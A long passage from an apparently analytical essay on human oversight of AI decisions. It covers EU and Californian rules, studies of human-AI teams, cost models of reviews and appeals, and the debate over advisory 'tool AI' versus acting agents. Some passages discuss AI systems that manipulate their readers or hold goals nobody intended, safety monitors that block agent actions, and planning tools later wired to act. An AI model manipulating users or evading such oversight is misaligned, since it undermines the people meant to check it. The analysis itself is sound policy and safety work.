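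For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exemptions for policing and border control. A lender whose system refuses loans while a supervisor watches a dashboard could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

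Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the company must normally tell them so. Providers or users that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

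None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch a product early and avoid redesigning it later.

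The delay was partly due to unfinished technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Even when the rest arrive, providers may find it hard to show that they have dealt with automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is difficult to enforce, and that by focusing on providers the Act neglects other causes, including the setting in which people work. For example, an on-screen warning will not do much for a reviewer who has too little time for each case.

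### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the underlying problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions that belongs to whoever has the relevant information. A manager who knows nothing about two proposals will usually accept the one that a better-informed subordinate recommends, so the subordinate in effect decides, even though the manager keeps the right to refuse.

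The same model can describe a person reviewing an AI's recommendations. Let *x* be the probability that the reviewer learns enough to decide independently, *k* the probability that the AI has a usable recommendation, and *s* the share of the full benefit *B* that the reviewer gets by following it. The reviewer chooses *x*, and greater certainty costs *cx*²/2. The best choice is

*x* = (1 − *ks*) × *B*/*c*.

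It is therefore worth putting less effort into checking when the AI's recommendations are better or when checking is harder. Suppose *B* equals *c* and *s* is 0.95. If the AI has a usable recommendation half the time, the reviewer chooses an *x* of 0.53, and the AI's recommendation decides 24 percent of cases. If it has one 90 percent of the time, *x* falls to 0.15 and its recommendation decides 77 percent. If *c* then doubles because checking is harder, that share rises to 83 percent. In all three cases, the reviewer keeps the same formal authority and chooses a sensible level of effort.

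An employer can also cause this by giving reviewers too many cases. Aghion and Tirole treated overload as one way real authority passes to subordinates. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, applies similar reasoning to AI inside companies. Targets for the number of cases completed reward quick acceptance, and each department assumes another has already checked. People remain formally accountable but engage less with the work. Holmström offers no measurements of this, but Cigna's batches fit the description closely.

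Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans studied the choice between a human and an AI decision-maker in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but a person works harder to learn about the options when given the authority to decide. An organisation that needs this effort may do better to let the person decide. It may even do better to invest less in making the AI reliable, because people have less reason to learn about the options themselves when the AI is very reliable.

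This is the best economic argument for reserving a decision for a human, but it holds only if the person wants to decide well. A doctor who will treat the patient again next month usually does. A claims reviewer whose employer counts completed files has the same formal authority but much less reason to use it. The decision-maker's incentives therefore matter as much as the right to decide, and SB 1120, Article 22 and the AI Act barely address them.

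### Whether people improve the decisions

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better. Newer AI systems outperform people at more tasks than the systems in these experiments did, so adding a person probably reduces performance more often now.

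In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky looked for the best way to divide work between people and an AI. In their online experiment, people judged whether statements were true, with or without an AI's prediction. Participants gave the prediction too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. Almost all the gain came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the prediction for the others added very little.

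Professional training does not reliably protect against bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors to diagnose, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half the doctors received AI advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for doctors who received advice without the errors. The researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make, so the trial does not show whether AI helps doctors overall. But the law relies on reviewers to correct a mistaken AI, and these doctors often failed to do so. The paid testers who caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous coding commands had the same difficulty.

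A person can also lose information that the AI already has. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people using whatever sources they liked. Much was lost in the conversation because participants left out symptoms or overlooked correct suggestions. The participants were members of the public using 2024 models, so the gap may be different for a professional with a complete file and a current model.

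The most encouraging evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. In the ordinary arm, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI arm, AI scored each scan for risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. Results published in 2025 showed that the AI arm detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. Results reported in 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI arm, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary arm. That difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a much higher rate in the AI arm. Because a radiologist read every scan in both arms, the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

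Using AI may also make reviewers worse at the work. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22 percent afterwards. Other changes over the same months may explain the drop. If AI did cause it, lawmakers who rely on human judgement also have to make sure that reviewers keep practising it.

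### Signatures, effort and appeals

A legislature that wants people to remain involved can require a signature, require effort, or give the affected person an appeal. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 100,000 claims a year, averaging $200 each, and 10 percent of those recommendations are wrong. A doctor's time costs $3 a minute. A 1.2-second click catches no mistakes, and a five-minute review catches 60 percent of them. An appeal takes a doctor 20 minutes and always finds the mistake. All of these figures except the 1.2 seconds are invented.

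| Rule | Cost of doctors' time | Wrong refusals left | Cost per mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | $6,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Five-minute minimum review | $1,500,000 | 4,000 | $250 |
| Signature, and 5% of everyone refused appeals | $306,000 | 9,500 | $612 |
| Signature, and 20% of those wrongly refused and 3% of the rest appeal | $288,000 | 8,000 | $144 |

An insurer free to choose would never pay for the five-minute review, which would take more than 8,000 hours of doctors' time instead of 33 and add $1.2 million in claims payments. Those payments only transfer money to the people entitled to it, so for society as a whole the rule is worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than $250 of harm beyond the payment itself. That much harm may be unlikely when a patient has already had a $200 blood test, but it is plausible when a patient will otherwise go without a scan. The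 minimum review time should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong refusal could do. The rule also works like a small tax on refusals. Since a review costs $15 and 94 percent of refusals are upheld, the insurer would save money by paying any flagged claim worth less than about $16 without review.

A caseload cap can cost the same and waste less of the doctor's attention. If a doctor can refuse at most 96 claims in an eight-hour day, each refusal still costs $15 of the doctor's time, but the doctor can spend 2 minutes on each of 80 simple claims and 20 minutes on each of the other 16. The insurer no longer saves anything by hurrying the doctor, because the day costs $1,440 either way. The cap has to count only hours spent on these claims. Otherwise the insurer could have a doctor click through 96 refusals in two minutes and do other work for the rest of the day.

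Neither rule guarantees attention, since a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. There is some evidence that forcing people to think helps. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it, though participants liked these designs least. A regulator could also slip known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted mistakes, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding study, measure care more directly than an approval rate does.

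The value of appeals depends on who files them. ProPublica reported that when Cigna considered adding one test to PxDx, it expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. If people appeal at the same rate whether or not the refusal was wrong, each correction in the example costs more than twice as much as under the five-minute rule. If wrongly refused patients appeal more often, appeals are the cheapest way to correct a mistake, because patients know things about their own case that no reviewer would think to look for. Even then, 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong refusals stand. Patients who are very ill, or who don't know they can appeal, are likely to be among those whose refusals stand.

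Both kinds of checking cost more per mistake as the AI improves. If only 1 percent of the recommended refusals are wrong, reviewing every case for five minutes costs $2,500 for each mistake corrected, and the better-targeted appeals cost about $980. The total cost of reviews stays at $1.5 million, while the total cost of appeals falls by about a third. Insurers will therefore press harder to drop compulsory reviews than to drop appeals. Appeals also let the AI act before a human checks its decision, which suits a disputed bill better than an urgent operation. They reveal only mistakes that hurt the person concerned, because people don't appeal when they are wrongly given a loan.

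## Proposals to keep advanced AI advisory

SB 1120 and Article 22 each reserve certain decisions for a person and leave AI free to act elsewhere. Some researchers would go much further and keep the most capable AI advisory on every subject, because they fear that such a system could do irreversible harm if it were free to act. People in this debate call an advisory system "tool AI" and one that acts "agent AI".

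### Karnofsky's tool AI

In a 2012 essay, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested modeling advanced AI on Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking its first choice. Karnofsky thought many people who worried about advanced AI had overlooked this simpler design. They expected advanced AI to pursue some goal relentlessly, and were trying to work out how to give it a safe one.

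In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action scores best on some measure. A tool then summarises the result for a person, including likely consequences and alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, so almost any program can run either way. IBM's Watson answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each. Karnofsky expected an advanced AI in tool mode to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe", and thought it might even help researchers make agents safe.

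Current products support the claim that advice and action can be separated. The same Claude model can answer questions in a chat window or edit files in Claude Code. These products also show that a supplier can turn a tool into an agent with little work.

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent researcher Gwern. Before its main arguments, it lists some ways in which advice can be dangerous. A person who checks each answer will sometimes miss a bad one, and will check less as trust grows. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a summary may leave out a drawback people would care about. Advice also changes the world when enough people follow it. For example, drivers who all take the route their phones recommend can cause a traffic jam.

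A comment under Karnofsky's essay, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, tries to sharpen the distinction. A tool would work out the best answer and, separately, how to present it clearly. A system that chose its wording for the effect on the reader would be behaving like an agent, even if it only produced text. By this standard, a chatbot trained to please its users may not be a pure tool. The commenter admitted that the more specific the distinction became, the less confident anyone could be that powerful AI would count as a tool.

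### The person as the slowest step

Gwern makes two separate arguments that agents will displace tools. The first is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the total time that a person's steps take, and suppose the AI's steps become *k* times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

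1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*).

The speedup can never exceed 1/*p*, however large *k* gets. If a person accounts for half the time, even an instantaneous AI can only double the speed.

| Person's share of the time | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

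The reward for removing the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes 10 minutes of a person's time and 10 minutes of the AI's. Removing the person makes it twice as fast. Once the AI needs only 1 minute, removing the person cuts the job from 11 minutes to 1, making it 11 times as fast. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to one that didn't.

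The 80 percent row has a real counterpart. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Faster AI alone could therefore shorten an average session by at most a fifth. The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), describes human attention as the bottleneck. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and non-technical staff would have needed half their week just to read their agents' output.

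However, an agent's waiting time is not necessarily a large loss. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session and waits for the other 80. The employee may spend only 8 of those 80 minutes on this session and the rest on other agents. With about a dozen such sessions open, one person can complete 7.5 an hour. Making the AI ten times faster would not change that rate, but halving the attention each session needs would double it.

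A company can relieve the bottleneck without removing the person by asking for their attention less often or making each check quicker. Wilmers and colleagues found employees doing this by building tools to monitor their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. Amdahl's law describes the limit for a fixed way of working, which these companies were changing.

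Delay also matters much more in some kinds of work than in others. A trading firm loses money within microseconds, but a patient renewing a lisinopril prescription loses little by waiting for a doctor to approve renewals in a daily batch.

People can become the weakest step as well as the slowest. In "advanced chess", where a player and a chess program compete as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and chose among them. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because a person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking the wrong square. This matches the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. But chess has fixed rules and a result that everyone accepts, and a person who adds nothing to a chess team may still notice that an insurer's software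 is ignoring a patient's other illness.

### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's second argument is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent, so a tool will give worse advice than an agent could. A system will learn more from the same resources if it can choose what to look at, which data to learn from, how long to think and when to consult an outside source, instead of passively receiving data.

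For example, a medical trial that checks its results along the way can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would treat. Researchers comparing several options also find the best one faster if they stop testing the obviously bad ones. Gwern cites gains of 50 percent or more over designs that divide the sample evenly. Modern AI systems make comparable choices internally, for instance when they focus on the most relevant parts of a text.

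An AI can do most of these things, such as deciding which policy document to read next or testing its own arithmetic, and still leave a person to sign and pay for a household's insurance. The argument is therefore stronger against a ban on training AI to choose and plan than against a rule that a person must carry out the result. Web searches and experiments fall in between. A search has few side effects, but an AI that could run laboratory experiments would learn things it could not learn from reading, and requiring a person to perform each experiment would slow that learning.

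Language models also get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed collections of text, which requires no action. Training through trial and error has since improved their reasoning and their ability to finish long tasks, so Gwern was right that acting helps. It is still uncertain how much capability a strictly advisory system would lose, and the loss probably varies a lot between answering questions about biology and running a company.

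### Where transaction-cost theory disagrees

Gwern argues that users will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He accepts that law, unusual circumstances, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing together may slow or stop their adoption, "but the pressure will always be there". This is close to the view that demand for AI that acts is unavoidable, with the important difference that if law can stop adoption, a regulator may be able to resist the pressure.

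Transaction-cost economics predicts the same pressure. But Amdahl's law counts only time, while the hand-over inequality also includes the residual loss and the cost of depending on a supplier, so it gives different answers for different steps, such as routine questions and disputed charges in customer service. The theory therefore predicts a mixture of tools and agents, whereas Gwern expects agents to win in most places.

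The theory also casts doubt on what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only give advice. Williamson rejected the same reasoning about selective intervention because nobody can enforce a promise to hold back. Likewise, an agent that could hold back may not do so at the right times. Gwern partly allows for this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Nobody has that data for rare disasters, and collecting it would require letting them happen.

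A larger gap in the economic argument concerns who bears the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing a checkpoint saves a company $1 million a year but adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster that costs $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so the checkpoint is worth keeping. But a company with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. It will remove the checkpoint and come out $900,000 ahead, while everyone else bears an expected loss of $4.9 million. Competition then favours the companies that take the risk. When agents displace tools in such a market, this shows that they are cheaper for the people who choose them, not that they are better overall.

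Make-or-buy theory is of little help in such cases, because it mainly compares costs that fall on the two parties to a deal. But a proposed limit still has to pass Williamson's test for reforms, with what people would lose under the limit taken into account.

### Three versions of restraint

Advocates of non-agentic AI disagree about what makes a system a tool. Karnofsky's tool could be extremely capable and general, as long as a person carried out its recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks this safeguard is not enough. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues argued that current training methods, which teach AI to imitate people and win their approval, can produce goals nobody intended. A system with such goals could manipulate the person reading its answers, even if it could only answer questions.

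Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and a second would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer would reflect all of them. For example, a doctor could ask how likely a drug is to cause bleeding in a certain patient and get a probability, but the system would have no goal of influencing whether the doctor prescribed it. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

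Bengio and colleagues expect that other people will build agents anyway, and propose also using Scientist AI to guard against them. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does something similar, though it is not built on these principles. In that role Scientist AI is no longer advisory in the sense used here, because its estimate can block an action without a person deciding to do so. This could make agents safer to use, which might increase the demand for them.

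Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses "tool AI" to mean any AI that people can control and that helps them with particular goals. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, summarises Tegmark as arguing that such systems could transform health care, climate policy and development without the danger of uncontrolled general intelligence. Tegmark has included self-driving cars among the benefits of tool AI. A self-driving car acts without anyone approving each turn, so this version of the proposal restricts autonomy only when it is combined with broad intelligence. It would allow the shopping and prescribing agents discussed earlier, provided they were narrow and controllable.

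This makes Tegmark's proposal less of a burden on users than Karnofsky's, because a household could still let an AI cancel its insurance. The burden would fall on people who want one system to do everything, and on developers, who currently save money by selling a single general model for thousands of uses.

Some people who share these fears doubt that developers can build tools even if they want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective. It adds that laboratories build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense.

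*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different problem. If a government restricted agents and promoted tools, the tools would become very good at planning. Someone would eventually connect one to a program that carries out its plans, and a highly capable agent would suddenly appear. The post suggests that speeding up the development of agents and slowing down planning tools might be safer, because the first influential agents would then be weak. This reasoning depends on a ban eventually failing. If the ban held, there would be no sudden release, and if it only delayed agents, people would at least have more time to prepare. Karnofsky's claim that calculation and action are easy to separate supports the post's worry, since a planning tool that is easy to separate from action is also easy to connect to it.

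### What lawmakers have tried to restrict

Legislators have seldom tried to limit AI autonomy itself. The clearest exception, a narrow one, is the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in 2023. The bill would have barred federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, even if the system performed better than people. Because its sponsors were not seeking the most efficient way to make a decision, an AI's ability to save a few minutes would not have been a reason to oppose the bill.

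Broader measures tend to treat autonomy as a warning sign. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, included long periods of autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence. It would have required developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release, but a system that passed could still act. California's SB 53, which became law the same month, counts certain serious crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight among the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for. It requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not limit what their systems may do unsupervised.

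None of these three measures would confine advanced AI in general to giving advice, and neither do the laws on prescribing and insurance, which protect particular decisions from weak systems as well as strong ones. In a 2025 essay, Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, proposed something closer to a tax on autonomy. Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face the strictest legal liability, and those that lack one of the three would face lighter rules. In the example of the $1 million checkpoint, liability would make the company take more of the harm to others into account, but only up to the value of its assets unless the law also required insurance.

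### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, tried to estimate what a general restriction would cost by modelling two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can replace both, and anyone with enough computing power can make more copies. Long-run growth comes from new ideas, which get harder to find, so it depends on the number of researchers. In Tool World, that number can grow only as fast as the population, a limit that doesn't apply in Agent World because copies of AI can do research.

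Sytsma ran the model many times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's output was about 3.6 times Tool World's, though Sytsma rounds this to three times and to nearly four elsewhere in the report. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew faster because agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

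A few extreme runs raise these averages substantially. If Tool World grew by 2 percent a year, a constant gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and a gap of 2.6 points would make it about 1.65 times as large. The averages of 3.6 are higher because growth feeds on itself in some runs, and in a few of them Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. Where AI made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, the growth advantage reached 25 points or more by 2045. Partial replacement brought much smaller gains. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power could run and how much the economy invested in computing.

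As Sytsma acknowledges, the result follows largely from the model's definitions, which put a human bottleneck in Tool World but not in Agent World. Agent World also assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and control, which is what advocates of tools doubt. The model therefore measures how much there is to gain from building agents that work safely. It can't show that anyone will build them, or that governments will be unable to stop their development.

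The comparison also differs from the choice that Karnofsky and Bengio describe. In RAND's Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that never reach general intelligence. Part of the 3.8 points therefore comes from using general rather than narrow AI, and only the rest comes from letting AI act rather than only advise. A very capable AI adviser that proposed experiments for people to carry out might do much better than Tool World, which grows only about 0.2 points a year faster than it would without AI.

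Sytsma calculates that staying in Tool World until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP. If the discount rate is 2 percentage points higher than the growth rate, all future output is worth 50 times this year's. A reduction of 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe that ended the economy would then be enough to justify staying, counting lost output but not lost lives. People who think the risk from agents is 10 percent would support staying on these terms, while those who think it is 1 percent would not, so the growth figures do little to settle their dispute.

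A country also doesn't have to choose one world permanently. Sytsma cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that adopting a risky technology gradually can be best because it gives society time to learn how dangerous the technology is. Sytsma also cites Charles Jones, who argues that growth stays manageable as long as AI progress depends on human labour, and that explosive growth and loss of control become real possibilities once it doesn't. By Jones's argument, Tool World's dependence on human labour makes it safer as well as poorer.

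### Whether users actually delegate

All of these arguments assume that people want AI to do the work for them. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers some evidence on this. A model sorts sampled conversations into two groups. In automated use, the person hands over a task with little discussion, or returns only to report what went wrong. In collaborative use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the person works on the task with Claude, asks for explanations, or has their own work checked.

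| Data from | Consumer app: automated | Consumer app: collaborative | Business use through the API: automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |

Companies use the API to build Claude into their own software, so often no person is there to talk with it. In the August data, automation overtook collaboration in the consumer app for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggested that the models had improved or that users had learned to trust them. But the team had also changed the model that classified conversations. With the previous model, the automated share would have been 45 percent, so about half of the apparent rise since January may come from the change in measurement. Three months later, Anthropic (2026) found in *Economic primitives*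 that collaboration was ahead again, and suggested that new features such as memory and file creation might have encouraged people to stay involved.

In *Learning curves*, which covers February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported another small rise in collaboration in the app and a sharp fall in automation among API users. These figures do not suggest a steady shift towards delegation, but they also don't measure delegation very well. A request such as "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as automated, though it leaves Claude almost nothing to decide and the person still has to do something with the translation. An AI's work can therefore count as fully automated and still be purely advisory in the sense used here.

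In the consumer app, greater familiarity with AI goes with less delegation. Appel and colleagues found that countries with more use per person automated less, even after controlling for differences in the tasks. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to refine work with Claude and less likely to hand it over completely. Their conversations were also more likely to succeed, by about 4 percentage points after controlling for task, model and country. These longer-term users may have been different from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Still, the pattern fits a transaction-cost explanation, in which someone who knows what a good result looks like may get it with less effort by correcting a draft than by conveying all the context in advance.

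Experienced users of Claude Code moved the other way, towards automatic approval. Anthropic's findings in the June 2026 edition help explain the difference. In the consumer products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single user prompt, although the requests were similar.

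The June edition also scored how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the consumer products overall, and higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from differences in what they asked for. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models far more often, but that does not account for the gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations served by Sonnet, the middle-sized model. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

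People choose which product to open, and someone who wants to hand over a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the comparison doesn't prove that the product made them delegate. It does show that a preference for working with AI step by step is not fixed, and that people will use a model in both forms if both are available. This is partly encouraging for advocates of tool AI, because design choices can evidently keep people involved without making the model weaker. But a supplier who wants more delegation can also get it by changing the product.

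The automated share for a single product can also be misleading. Anthropic reported that coding work was moving out of the consumer app and into more automated workflows. Suppose 45 percent of use is automated in the app and 90 percent in an agent product. If the agent product grows from a tenth of all use to four-tenths, the overall automated share rises from about 50 to 63 percent, even though neither product's share changes. The June edition's main text gives no overall share that would show whether this has happened.

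People seem to stay most involved in the highest-value work. Anthropic found that in work-related conversations, users took about 1.5 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third, and Claude also produced more per turn. Fortune (2026) reported in July that no occupation in the US government's catalogue had all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its errors. Both findings are about current models, and people may stay involved in high-value work only until AI makes fewer mistakes at it.

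For the June edition, Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their recent sessions. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but the sample leaned heavily towards programmers and managers, and people enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. The survey also asked what respondents hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described working with AI on things that felt meaningful, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so at least some wanted both.

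## Which frictions lasted and which a regulator can keep

How far AI acts for users depends only partly on what they want. In each of the six cases, there was an obstacle between the advice and the action, and who had the power to remove it varied.

| Case | Step at issue | Main friction | Who controls it | Has it weakened, and why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Approving an agent's single actions | The approval prompt | The supplier and the user | Yes. Users approved almost everything, and a classifier caught more |
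| Customer service | Settling a customer's case | The cost of mistakes, liability and changing supplier | The company and its supplier | Yes for routine questions, less for unusual cases, where mistakes cost more |
| Shopping | Placing the order | The store's refusal to admit outside agents | The store, within limits set by courts | Partly. Amazon still blocks agents but lost its injunction |
| Prescribing | Renewing a prescription | The licence to prescribe | State and federal authorities | Partly. Utah grants temporary exemptions to widen access |
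| Reserved decisions | Refusing a claim or a loan | The required human decision | Legislatures, regulators and courts | The rules stand, but the review behind them may be nominal |
| Advanced AI | Carrying out what the AI recommends | No general rule, only the developer's choice | Developers, unless a legislature acts | Yes. Users want agents, and developers already sell them |

The approval prompt gave way fastest, while the Californian and European rules on who decides are still in force. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that how long a friction lasts may depend on who has to agree to remove it.

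### Four kinds of friction

Errors and checking time usually shrink as AI improves, though at different rates. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use transaction-cost economics to argue that rigorous monitoring of high-stakes work could cost so much that a human remains cheaper, though they expect easy monitoring to favour AI for routine tasks. All three work at Google DeepMind, and their paper offers a framework without measurements.

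Liability and lock-in depend on contracts and on the law that fills the gaps in them. Better AI removes neither, and lock-in tends to grow with use. Hydari and Muzaffar expect some companies to divide their work accordingly. An insurer might let any outside agent extract the details of a claim, but keep the final review in-house. In their view, the quality of an answer does not make up commercially for having nobody who can defend it.

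A private gatekeeper such as Amazon keeps a friction only as long as it is profitable. That makes the friction a poor public safeguard, because the gatekeeper can drop it for a share of the revenue or admit only its own agent. A legislature can require stores to admit agents or give stores a clear right to refuse them.

Legal frictions differ from others because the two parties who would gain from dropping them can't just agree to do so. They have to change the law, win an exemption, take the work elsewhere or cheat.

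### When a legal friction holds

Suppose a law requires a person to perform or check a step. Let *G* be what a company would gain per case by skipping the person, *q* the chance that the authorities find out, *F* the penalty and *e* the cost of hiding the breach. A company that cares only about money will obey as long as

*G* < *qF* + *e*.

Better AI raises *G*, but only up to a limit. Even a free AI that made no mistakes could save only the person's time, the hand-off, and the waiting and extra checks that the interruption causes elsewhere. A rule that adds little delay or work therefore faces limited pressure, however good AI becomes.

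Take the lisinopril renewal that costs $17 when a doctor performs it. Suppose a pharmacist could pocket the whole $17 by dispensing without valid authority, at a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a licence worth $1 million. The expected penalty is $100, so the rule holds. Now suppose a state requires a five-minute review of every insurance refusal, which takes $15 of a doctor's time. If the regulator spots one skipped review in 2,000 and fines the insurer $10,000, the expected penalty is only $5 and the insurer will skip the reviews. Compulsory time logs that let auditors spot one in 100 would raise it to $100. (All the penalties and detection rates are invented.)

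These two examples differ in how much the state can observe. A prescription passes through a pharmacy, where someone has a duty to examine it. A refusal also leaves a record with a doctor's name on it, but the record doesn't show whether the doctor read the file. A law that made programmers approve each of an agent's commands would be even harder to enforce, because the approvals would happen on private computers.

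Evasion also has to be difficult. Getting around the pharmacist requires forging records or finding an accomplice. An insurer only has to hurry its doctors, because their signatures look the same either way. Amazon's private ban on agents has a similar weakness, since Comet could pass for an ordinary browser.

A rule lasts longer if few people have a sympathetic reason to escape it. Hardly anyone needs an AI that can launch nuclear weapons, so the bill to forbid one would attract few requests for exemptions. By contrast, many Utah residents have no regular doctor, and officials who wanted to help them approved one pilot exemption and then several more. Each exemption also gives a company and its customers a reason to defend it.

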